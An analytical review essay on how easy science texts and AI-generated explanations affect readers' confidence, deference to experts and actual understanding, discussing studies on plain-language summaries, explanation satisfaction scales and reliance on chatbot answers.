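Researchers often fail to distinguish between knowing that one's knowledge is incomplete, wanting more information, and being willing to defer to an expert. A text can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a man who has read the everyday statin explanation may know that his knowledge is incomplete but not want to learn more, because he doesn't take statins. He might instead read three more articles and make up his own mind, or do whatever his doctor recommends. The distinction matters because a reader who stops wanting more articles is in much less danger than one who stops listening to his doctor.

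### Asking people about their limits

In *Gaining insight through explaining*, 155 German-speaking adults read a news article about using artificial intelligence to predict severe storms. Before and after the task, they rated how much they and experts in the field "generally know" about the subject, from 1 to 7. They also answered nine questions on intellectual humility, about whether they might be wrong about the topic and how well they could tell what was true. They rated 15 strategies for what to do next, from "I would never do this" to "I would definitely do this", with separate groups of items for searching for further information, deferring to further experts and relying on their own judgment.

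Participants thought they knew more after reading the popular article. Their ratings of experts also rose, but by less, so the gap narrowed, though they still placed themselves far below the experts (by about 2.5 points in the researchers' statistical model). Relying on their own judgment was the least popular strategy. The study had no difficult version of the article, so it can't show whether easy wording affects any of these results.

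People who rated their own knowledge higher scored slightly lower on humility (a correlation of −0.21) but were slightly more inclined to defer to further experts (0.17). These correlations are weak, and the researchers examined many of them, so one or two may be flukes. But if deference were just awareness of one's limits, people who thought they knew more should have been less willing to defer. Perhaps someone who has learned a little about forecasting has a better idea of whom to ask.

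Most easiness experiments can't separate these attitudes so finely, and nearly all of them record only what people say they would do. People who say they would consult a doctor may not go, since that takes an appointment and perhaps a morning off work. If 60% of readers said they would ask a doctor after a difficult text and 40% after an easy one, but only a tenth of those people did, the actual rates would be 6% and 4%, and the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to two. Stated intentions can also understate what people do, since someone who sees no need for an expert may still bring up the article at her next checkup.

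Salzmann and colleagues suggest offering people a download link to the full paper, so that researchers could see who uses it. The weather-forecasting study partly did this by sending three more articles to anyone who said they wanted them, although saying so takes little effort.

In the same study, 79 participants also explained the article in writing to an imaginary acquaintance. According to the article, the software recognized a telltale cloud shape with 99% accuracy but predicted severe weather with only 64% accuracy. Only eight of the 79 explanations mentioned any scientific uncertainty or the writer's reliance on one article, and 62 gave a simple, conclusive account. So people who rated themselves well below the experts mostly left out their limits when they passed the information on. This may be partly because the instructions asked for detail but didn't mention caveats.

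### Readers who work in the field

In *Communicating research to practitioners*, Mohajerzad, Martin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the easiness effect also occurs among adult education practitioners, even though they should know more than most people about how research in their field works. In a survey of 1,267 continuing education institutions, they randomly assigned participants to read research findings in an easy, a less scientific or a scientific text. They compared the groups using the difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in one group's answers from the change in another's.

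The sample was about as large as the one in which Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks found no such effect from avoiding jargon, so small samples can't fully explain the positive results. But as in the climate experiment, the difference alone doesn't show whether the easy text made readers feel less dependent on experts or the scientific text made them feel more dependent.

The practitioners' attitude is also harder to call a mistake. Suppose a text reports that adults drop out of evening classes less often if a teacher phones them after their first absence. A woman who has run evening classes for twenty years can compare this with what she has seen, but only if she understands the text. She still can't tell whether the researchers had a proper comparison group, but she may not need to know that to decide whether to try a few phone calls.

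### A little knowledge

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), Joana Gonçalves de Sá, Lackner and colleagues used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years, to study how confidence varies with general scientific knowledge. Respondents answered questions about scientific facts and could choose "don't know". The researchers treated a tendency to give wrong answers rather than choose "don't know" as overconfidence, since people who know their limits should choose it when they don't know the answer.

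Overconfidence measured this way peaked among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes towards science. Gonçalves de Sá says in Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) that people who knew very little or a great deal were more likely to admit that they didn't know an answer.

The measure is useful because nobody has to rate their own knowledge. But it can't distinguish a firm misconception from a guess, and guessing raises people's scores. Suppose two people each know the answers to two of ten true-or-false questions. One says "don't know" to the other eight and scores 2. The other guesses, gets four of the eight right and scores 6. They know equally little, but the guesser looks like someone with intermediate knowledge and too much confidence. Very low scorers will mostly be people who don't guess, which could help explain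 why they seem so modest. Guessing wouldn't explain why overconfidence falls again among the most knowledgeable.

People's ratings of their own knowledge can give a different picture. Dolan (2022), in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*, reports that the people most opposed to the scientific consensus tended to know the least and to rate their knowledge the highest. Because that study used self-ratings and sorted people by their opposition to the consensus, both results could be right. Someone can rate her knowledge highly in general and still answer "don't know" to a particular question she can't answer.

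Gonçalves de Sá hypothesizes that removing the complexity from science may create a society that is "not very knowledgeable, but very confident". The study is correlational, so it can't show that simplified science, or even intermediate knowledge, makes anyone overconfident. Confident people may pick up more popular science, or another characteristic, such as sex, may affect both. Men were more likely than women never to answer "don't know".

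### Clarity as a signal to stop

Gonçalves de Sá imagines a reader who thinks "Oh, OK, I got it" and looks no further. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a possible explanation in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough about something. Nguyen proposes that they use the feeling of clarity that normally comes with understanding. They keep thinking until things seem clear, then turn to something else.

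Feeling that they understand an explanation doesn't guarantee that people do. To be certain, they would have to do the investigation that the feeling lets them skip. If a manipulator can make a false account feel clear, people will stop examining it before they reach its flaws. Like someone who invents a remedy, he can choose whatever story feels clearest.

A manipulator can imitate much more than easy wording. People who understand a subject can sort new cases, see how things connect and explain them to others. Someone who believes that drug companies bribe doctors to prescribe statins can do all of this too. She can explain why her doctor recommends statins, why the trials came out well and why a newspaper defended the drugs. The explanations come to her quickly, and each feels like an insight. If a critic points to another favorable trial, she can explain that one the same way.

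Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories in political echo chambers and simple scores for complicated values. In the second case, nobody has to intend to deceive. A university may have good administrative reasons to calculate grade averages, but students may start to judge their education by them and, because the number seems so clear, never ask whether it measures what they wanted to learn.

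Trout considers the sense of understanding a poor guide and recommends relying on predictions and tests instead. Nguyen answers that this advice suits scientists, who can leave some of the checking to the next generation, but is little help to someone who has to decide how to vote. He therefore doesn't blame people for using clarity as a shortcut.

Nguyen calls his view that clarity can end inquiry a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The easiness experiments support part of it, since readers in several of them felt less need for an expert after an easy text. But in one experiment plain summaries made readers more interested in the full article, and in another plain videos didn't reduce interest. If clarity ended all inquiry, interest should have fallen. Clarity may instead lead readers to stop asking whether a study is right while making them more curious about what else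 it found.

A stronger test would give people clear and unclear versions of the same flawed account, let them look things up, and record how many check before deciding. It could also compare an account that is merely easy to read with one that seems to explain everything.

Nguyen's remedy is to grow suspicious of ideas that seem too clear, as people have learned to be suspicious of snacks that taste a little too good. This would be a bad rule for judging wording, because it would lead readers to trust a badly written patient leaflet over a well-written one. It makes more sense for theories that make every objection easy to answer.

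### Is the added confidence an error?

Scharrer's group regards readers' added confidence as a mistake. Their case comes to roughly this:

1. Judging a scientific claim reliably requires expertise.
2. An easy text doesn't give readers that expertise.
3. Readers nevertheless trust their own judgment more after an easy text than after a difficult one.
4. So their trust is misplaced.

Easy texts can raise readers' confidence without making them overconfident. Suppose readers judge 60% of health claims correctly whichever kind of text they read, but expect to be right about 45% of the time after difficult texts and 58% after easy ones. The easy texts have inflated their confidence by 13 percentage points, since accuracy hasn't changed, but have also given them a more accurate view of their own ability. Readers of the difficult texts underestimate themselves more, and may ask an expert for help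 they don't need or ignore a warning they had understood correctly.

Scharrer's group could reply that these readers reached the right level of confidence by luck. If wording makes no difference to how well people judge claims, it shouldn't affect how much they trust their judgment, and an even easier text might raise their confidence above 60%. That is a fair criticism of how readers form their confidence, but it doesn't show that easy texts leave them overconfident.

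The requirement of expertise is also ambiguous. A layperson needs expertise to assess the statin trials, but she can usually form a true belief about statins without it by reading accurate summaries and believing them. A reader who tells researchers that she can decide whether a claim is true may mean only that she has just read the answer in a journal that checks its facts.

If so, the reader's confidence should depend on who wrote the text. In the experiments on source credibility, it depended both on the author and on how easy the text was, even when the author had little credibility. A reader who credits her success to her own judgment will trust that judgment again when the next clear text comes from a company selling supplements. This reply is convincing for experiments in which readers knew little about the source. It is weaker outside the laboratory, where people often choose what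 to read because they already trust the publisher.

Many decisions don't require a reliable judgment. Suppose acting on a claim would do nine times as much good if the claim is true as it would do harm if the claim is false. Then acting is worthwhile as long as the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true. Someone with sore muscles who likes ginger tea can drink some without consulting anyone, whether she thinks it has a 30% or a 70% chance of working.

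But the reader has to know what she stands to lose, and that can take expertise too. An article might recommend grapefruit juice as a cheap and harmless source of vitamins. Grapefruit can raise the level of some statins in the blood, though, and a reader who considers breakfast a trivial decision won't think of asking a pharmacist. So readers can safely trust a rough grasp when they know the risks from experience, as they do with ginger tea. They can't learn from an easy text that plays down the risks whether they are in such a situation.

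Finally, following an argument gives readers some evidence about whether it is sound, so an easy text may improve their judgment a little without making them experts. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and readers find no flaw in 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. An argument in which they find no flaw then has a 54% chance of being sound, compared with the 50% that a reader who couldn't follow it should assume.

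In this example, readers are justified in raising their confidence in the argument by only 4 points. They would not be justified in raising it at all if unsound arguments survived as often as sound ones, which is likely when a skillful writer sets out to deceive them. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, makes a related point about the experience of something seeming clearly true. Philosophers have concentrated on favorable cases, in which this experience might give a person some justification for her belief, but Nie argues that in less favorable cases it can do harm by compelling her to believe.

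The argument that readers are wrong to feel more confident is therefore strongest for the invented medical claims in the early easiness experiments, and much weaker for an accurate summary from a publisher the reader has good reason to trust.

### Two vaccine summaries

Salzmann and colleagues think that greater confidence could encourage people to base decisions on science, provided that the science is valid and the simplification is accurate. Readers often can't check either condition. Suppose there are two short summaries of an imaginary vaccine, both of which a layperson can follow. According to the accurate one, the vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a virus so that the body can respond quickly to the real thing. According to the false one, the vaccine keeps the immune system so busy that it can't fight other infections.

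To separate confidence from agreement, suppose 600 people believe a summary whether its wording is easy or difficult. After reading the difficult version, 360 of them want to ask a doctor before deciding, but only 240 do after reading the easy one. The easy wording has led 120 more people to decide for themselves.

With the accurate summary, those 120 get vaccinated straight away. If they had wanted to ask a doctor first, some would never have done so and would have stayed unvaccinated. With the false summary, the 120 refuse the vaccine straight away, although a doctor could have corrected them. The table assumes that doctors always recommend the vaccine and that patients take their advice.

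| Share of people who do ask, of those who want to | Extra people vaccinated because of easy wording (accurate summary) | Extra people unvaccinated because of easy wording (false summary) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 12 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 12 | 108 |

If people who mean to ask a doctor rarely do, added confidence helps a good deal when the summary is accurate and does little extra harm when it is false. If they usually do ask, added confidence helps little when the summary is accurate and does a good deal of harm when it is false, because it replaces a conversation that would have caught the error. The same confidence rating on a questionnaire could therefore be good or bad, depending on how easily people can see a doctor or talk to a pharmacist.

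Real doctors sometimes have a reason to advise against a vaccine, such as a patient's weakened immune system, so even the reader of an accurate summary can lose something by not asking. Her confidence turned out well, but it didn't come from an ability to tell an accurate summary from a false one, since she would have felt just as sure after reading the false one.

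## Whether people learn more from the AI explanations they rate highly

A chatbot that describes how statins lower cholesterol is explaining a subject, and its explanation is wrong if statins don't work that way. A hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack, and lists her age and blood pressure as the main reasons, is explaining its own output. That explanation is wrong if the estimate depended on something else, even though age and blood pressure do affect the risk. Suppose the program has learned to give higher estimates to patients who had a scan at the weekend, because hospitals mostly scan emergencies then. An explanation of its estimate that named the weekend scan would be correct, even though the timing of a scan doesn't cause heart attacks.

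Either kind of explanation is useful only if people understand more after reading it, but many evaluations only ask people how clear or satisfying they found it. These ratings could still help if better explanations got higher average ratings, or if people who gave higher ratings had understood more.

### Summaries written by people and by AI

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected both ratings and test scores. They took 50 scientific abstracts that already had human-written plain language summaries and had a language model write six more for each. Four of the prompts asked for a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), one asked for all four, and one didn't specify any. 150 crowd workers in the United States without medical training rated summaries on these four qualities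 and on whether they gave the necessary background. The workers also answered multiple-choice questions and wrote down what they remembered.

None of the AI versions got a significantly higher rating than the human summaries, and only the version meant to be informative got a significantly lower one, for background. But readers answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The amount they recalled in their own words did not differ significantly.

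The researchers also found that the AI summaries were easier to read than the human ones by standard readability formulas, which mostly depend on word and sentence length. A publisher relying on these formulas would therefore have chosen the AI summaries, even though tests with readers favored the human ones. Asking the model for simplicity produced the summaries with the lowest simplicity ratings.

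Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI summaries were harder to understand, which is one possible reason for the lower scores. But readers of every version answered the same questions, so they would also score lower if a summary was clear but left out a fact they needed for an answer. The human summaries were also the shortest, so their readers had less text to search. Newer models may write summaries that teach readers as much as the human ones did.

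Average ratings barely differed between the versions, but higher ratings went with better scores. Guo and colleagues analyzed 459 responses that passed strict quality checks, adjusting for some people scoring better overall and some abstracts being easier. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.037 to 0.048 higher, depending on which quality people rated. This is about 4 to 5 percentage points if the normalized scores run from 0 to 1.

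The two results are compatible. Someone with asthma may follow a summary about inhalers more easily than most people, rate it as clearer and answer more questions correctly, whoever wrote it. Differences like this between readers link ratings to scores without making either version look better. The table below uses invented numbers to show the average test score of readers who gave each rating.

| Rating | Score after the human summary | Score after the AI summary |
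|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 75% | 65% |

If equal numbers of readers give each rating, both summaries average 4, even though readers of the human-written one score 10 points higher at every rating. These ratings would help a teacher somewhat, but they wouldn't help a publisher choose between the summaries.

The ratings may also have been too weakly related to understanding to show the difference. Judging from the margins of error that Guo and colleagues report, the correlation between ratings and scores was only about 0.10 to 0.14. If the human summaries raised scores by 10 percentage points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and ratings tracked this gain as weakly as they tracked other differences in understanding, the human summaries would be rated only about 0.04 standard deviations higher. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 10,000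 complete responses per version, and the study had fewer than 200 on average. So the similar ratings don't prove that readers missed the difference, but a publisher could not have used the ratings to find it.

The automatic measures ROUGE and BLEU, which count overlapping words between a summary and a reference text, did not significantly predict readers' scores. QAEval, which is based on answering questions, predicted them about as well as the readers' own ratings did.

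Ratings also may not reflect how much of a summary people read. In three experiments with about 200 people each, *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries at three levels of complexity, written by experts or by AI. Readers could open each section separately, including one on the study's limitations. The simplest summaries generally gave people who knew little about the topic the best reading experience. People who knew more, and so were best equipped to make use of the limitations, found the simple summaries as engaging as the complex ones but skipped more sections of them, most often the limitations. They did this even in the experiment where the simple summaries explained details instead of removing them.

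### Learning in conversation

In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analyzed 397 conversations between a chatbot and 152 people about political issues, including crime, air quality and unemployment. The studies were set in the United States and India. Before and after talking to the chatbot, participants answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence in their understanding of it. The chatbot drew on a set of news articles and was instructed to guide people through the questions without supplying the answers.

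When explanations made up a larger share of the chatbot's replies, participants' confidence rose more, but their knowledge did not. The estimated relationship with knowledge was negative, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The researchers argue that explanations contribute to learning by affecting people's engagement. They measured engagement by counting words in people's messages that suggest reasoning or doubt, such as "think" and "realize". They found a significant indirect link from explanation through engagement to knowledge, but this link was negative too, so more explanation went with smaller gains. Perhaps people who get a full explanation do less thinking themselves. Longer conversations went with larger knowledge gains only among people who wrote more reflectively or felt more capable of understanding politics.

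These are correlations, and the chatbot's replies depended on what people wrote. Someone who already knew most of the answers might have asked the chatbot to explain the last few details. Her confidence could then have risen a lot while her score had little room to improve, even if the explanations didn't mislead her. Still, a company that measured only confidence would have concluded that more explanation was better.

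Every participant talked to the chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have learned more by searching the web or reading the articles themselves. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to a chatbot or a search engine and give everyone the same test afterwards.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

When an AI system explains its own output, researchers often measure explanation satisfaction, which is how clear, sufficient, complete or helpful people rate the explanation. A common questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues, in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as that the explanation seems complete or that they understand how the system works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that the scale is widely used although nobody has validated it psychometrically.

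Researchers can test understanding by forward simulation, which means asking a person to predict the system's output for a new case. Someone who understands how the hospital program uses weekend scans should predict a higher estimate for a patient scanned on Sunday, even if they disagree with that estimate.

Earlier research had found evidence that people overrate their understanding of AI systems. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people received explanations of individual outputs. They rated their own understanding lower after taking a test, much as people rate their understanding of zippers lower after trying to explain how one works. People can easily make this mistake when an explanation covers only one output. A woman who learns that a bank's program refused her a loan because of her debts still doesn't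 know how much debt the program would have accepted, or whether a higher income would have made up for it.

Baer and colleagues tested how people's understanding depends on whether the explanation is correct. They showed 200 people jagged lines, like charts of share prices, and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each line A or B. The AI was imaginary and followed a simple rule. In each line, one peak (for A) or valley (for B) determined the label, and others of similar size had no effect. Colored shading marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. People practiced on 20 lines, seeing the AI's label after each prediction, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

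The study randomly assigned people to see shading that overlapped with the right part of the line by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Because the researchers invented the lines and the rule, they knew exactly how correct each explanation was, which is rarely possible with a real AI system. Participants also couldn't rely on what they already knew, as they might if an AI were labeling photographs of birds.

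The table shows the results for three of the groups. Someone who guessed would get half of the labels right.

| Overlap with the right part | Labels predicted correctly | People who agreed that they understood how the AI works | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

(The group with 85% overlap predicted 62.5% of labels correctly. The data can't show whether this was really worse than the 69.0% of the group with fully correct explanations.)

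More people said they understood when the explanations were fully correct. But about two in five said so even after explanations that left the average person barely better than a coin toss. A company that tested only the explanations with 70% overlap might have taken these ratings as evidence that 40% of users understood its system.

The ratings were less informative about individuals. Averaged across the groups, Baer and colleagues' five satisfaction items correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with one another, but at no more than 0.24 with how many labels people predicted correctly. Someone who found the explanations helpful probably also found them complete, but we could infer little from that about whether she could predict what the AI would do.

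Baer and colleagues call that average partly misleading. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. With correlations of that size, the person who gave the higher rating would also predict more accurately in about 59 to 64% of pairs. In the other three groups, most of the correlations were close to zero.

Luck can explain some of this. With 20 predictions, guessers' scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points from luck alone. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, the standard deviation was about 13 points, so only 20 to 30% of the variation in scores reflected real differences that could correlate with ratings. With fully correct explanations, the standard deviation was 24 points and about 85% of the variation was real. So the near-zero correlations in the groups with the worst explanations don't show that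 people there were poor judges of their own understanding, because they had hardly any understanding to judge.

This explanation fits the group with 85% overlap less well, because about two-thirds of the variation there was real but most ratings did not correlate with accuracy. Baer and colleagues suggest that the link between ratings and understanding breaks down before understanding itself does. But with 51 people in each group, the typical chance error in a correlation is about 0.14, so this pattern could also be due to chance.

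Forward simulation is also an imperfect test of understanding. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, but only 12 of them could describe the rule. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have learned which shapes went with which label without being able to put it into words. More than half of the group predicted fewer than 16 labels correctly, and some did no better than chance, even though the shading had shown them exactly where to look.

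The explanation method that people rate highest may not be the best when all the candidates come from real systems. Baer and colleagues cite a comparison by Kares and colleagues of three methods for highlighting the parts of an image that an AI relied on. Which method came out best depended on whether the methods were compared by people's ratings, tests of their understanding or computed measures of quality.

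### Explanations without information

An explanation can also be true but teach people nothing. Shymanski and colleagues call these explanations placebic, a term from 1970s research by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues. That research found that people would accept a less informative excuse when the inconvenience was small.

Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 participants to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the American public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends mainly on how long a person will live. Marriage complicates the choice because some people can claim benefits based on a spouse's record.

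Everyone practiced on ten cases and saw the right answers, which came from an online calculator. One group also got actionable explanations, which contained information they could use, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another group got placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual" for the same case. The third group got no explanations. All three groups then did ten new cases without help. Since the calculator's answer counted as correct, choosing the best age to file meant predicting the calculator's answer.

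| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were about half a year (0.6 standard deviations) closer to the best age than people who had read placebic ones. Their advantage over people who had read no explanations was smaller, and it was significant for their accuracy bonuses but not for their average error (p = 0.073).

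Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whichever kind of explanation it gave. Shymanski and colleagues conclude from this that satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. But only one of the three statements behind this rating was about the explanations. The other two were about whether people enjoyed the agent and enjoyed working with it, which they can do without learning anything from it.

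Participants also rated more directly whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases. They rated the actionable explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher. This difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but the data were too imprecise to show that the ratings were practically the same. So people may well notice, at least a little, when an explanation contains nothing useful, if researchers ask them how useful it was rather than how much they liked the agent.

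People who made smaller errors also rated the explanations as more helpful, with a correlation of 0.32. But they gave these ratings after a test in which they saw their error and bonus after every case. People who had just earned most of the available money had reason to rate the explanations highly, whatever they thought when they read them, so the correlation may not show that people could tell how much they had learned. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by withholding the AI's labels during the test.

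### Higher ratings without a test

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied charts that show how an AI system reached its output, many of which are hard for non-specialists to read. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a short text to accompany each chart. They showed 128 people seven charts with and without the texts, in random order. The charts came from applications such as estimating credit risk and finding defects in circuit boards.

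With the texts, people's average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Their trust in the system's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results. But the researchers did not test whether people understood the systems better. They acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding and recommend adding comprehension checks in high-stakes settings.

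The other results don't show whether the texts taught people anything. Felt understanding rose most among people who rarely used such charts, and for the two charts that people found hardest without help. We would expect this if the texts taught people something, since these people had the most to learn, but also if people were confused by a chart and relieved to find a few clear paragraphs beside it.

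People spent only about 5% longer on the pages with the texts, a difference that could be due to chance, even though those pages had much more to read. The texts may have saved people time working out the chart, or people may have skimmed them and felt reassured that an explanation was there.

Nearly all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in felt understanding. Truss and colleagues see this as evidence that people trusted the systems more because they felt they understood them better. But people might have rated the pages with texts higher on both questions just because they liked those pages more. Some of the texts also gave people a separate reason to trust the systems. The one about circuit boards said that highlighting had raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82% to 93%. A reader can remember that figure and sensibly trust the system more without knowing how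 it works.

A few questions about the circuit boards would have helped show what people learned. The text explains that yellow areas show where the system found something unusual, but not what is wrong there. Researchers could ask people whether a yellow area identifies the type of defect, or show them two new boards and ask which one the system would give the lower quality score.

People sometimes underrate their understanding of AI systems. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, had 15 people explore a display of an AI system's estimate of a sample patient's diabetes risk. The researchers compared nine participants' ratings of their own understanding with scores based on interviews. Six of the nine underrated their understanding of the risk estimate, and eight underrated their understanding of the controls for changing the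 patient's weight, age or smoking status.

This is weak evidence. The participants were the researchers' classmates, colleagues and relatives, and most had a background in science or technology. The interview scores may also have been generous, or may not measure the same thing as people's ratings of themselves. One participant didn't know whether the percentage on the screen was the patient's ten-year or lifetime risk.

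## Satisfying AI explanations, wrong answers and choosing by user ratings

People often read an AI system's explanation to decide whether to believe its answer. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she can drink grapefruit juice with her statin. This is true of some statins but not others, so a good explanation would help her accept the answer if it is right for her drug and reject it if it is wrong. Two rates measure how well explanations do this. The acceptance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and the rejection rate is the share of its wrong answers that they reject.

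How often people agree with the AI is a poor substitute for these rates. In the invented figures below, half of the AI's answers are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

Explanation A makes people agree with the AI more often, but they accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so their judgments are no better than chance. Explanation B leaves agreement at 60%, so researchers who measured only agreement would think it had no effect, even though people now judge four in five answers correctly.

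### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both rates with 125 high school graduates. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight math, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, and four of the answers were wrong. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They paid each person $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

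One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that the model DeepSeek R1 produces before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, written by another model that the researchers had asked to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

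After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The table's last column averages the two rates, which gives the share of correct judgments when half of the answers are right.

| | Found helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | not asked | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
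| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% |

People most often rated the one-sided explanations helpful, but they rejected the fewest wrong answers after reading them. They found the reasoning traces helpful in only 56.5% of responses, yet judged the answers about as well with them as with anything else. A company that chose explanations by user ratings would pick the one-sided kind, and its users would reject wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than with the two-sided kind.

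These differences are uncertain because each rate comes from only about 100 judgments. Chance typically shifts the difference between two groups by about 7 points, or more if some people are generally more trusting than others. So the 11-point gap is suggestive at best, and the rejection rate with one-sided explanations (42.0%) is too close to the rate with the answer alone (45.8%) to show that those explanations did harm.

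Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion about traces. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. But people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same number of wrong ones. Even one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. "False trust", the researchers' measure of the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

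Which explanation is best also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would make more correct judgments with the one-sided explanations than with the two-sided ones whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 67% with two-sided ones. But wrongly accepting an answer may matter more than wrongly rejecting one. A patient who wrongly accepts advice that grapefruit is safe with her drug may end up with too much of the drug in her blood, while wrongly rejecting that advice only means going without the juice.

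The ratings also didn't consistently indicate whether a person had judged a particular answer correctly. With the two-sided explanations, people were right 64% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 51% of the time when they didn't. With the traces, they were right 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they didn't. People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful mainly because they had decided to believe the answer.

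### Logic questions where explanations helped

Another experiment found large benefits from explanations that people also rated highly. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and technology students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly. The students saw its answer before choosing their own, and earned money for each correct choice. Depending on their group, they saw the AI's answer alone or with the AI's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the AI gave each option.

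| | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Correct overall | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |

A student recovers from the AI's wrong answer by rejecting it and choosing the right one. This is harder than just rejecting it, because the student could switch to another wrong answer.

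The AI explanations improved both rates, and students also rated them highest for clarity and trust, so a company choosing by ratings would have made the best choice. Ratings would have been less reliable for ranking the other two, because students rated the probabilities slightly higher than the expert explanations for clarity and trust but chose fewer correct answers with them.

Each group had only 20 students, so its recovery rate is based on 80 answers. If we treat those answers as independent, the 20-point gain from AI explanations is about 2.7 times its standard error. This rough estimate is a better guide than the paper's own test of recovery, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Even the best group recovered from fewer than half of the AI's errors.

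### Why the results conflict

Both studies found that explanations made people accept more right answers. Their results conflict on wrong answers, but part of that conflict may be chance, because the exam study's results are compatible with one-sided explanations raising the rejection rate by as much as 10 points.

The tasks also differ in how easily people can check an explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. For example, suppose the premises are that everyone who takes a certain drug has regular blood tests, and that Maria has regular blood tests. If the AI concludes that Maria takes the drug, its explanation has to go from "everyone who takes it is tested" to "everyone who is tested takes it", and a careful reader can see that this doesn't follow. An explanation of a difficult integral also lists its steps, but someone who never learned the method can't tell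 whether they're valid.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason why AI explanations worked less well in their experiments with visual puzzles. Verbal explanations may be of little use for such puzzles because people have to translate them back into shapes. In one experiment, 100 students had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Those who read AI explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%, though the differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the type of puzzle may not be the only reason for the weaker results.

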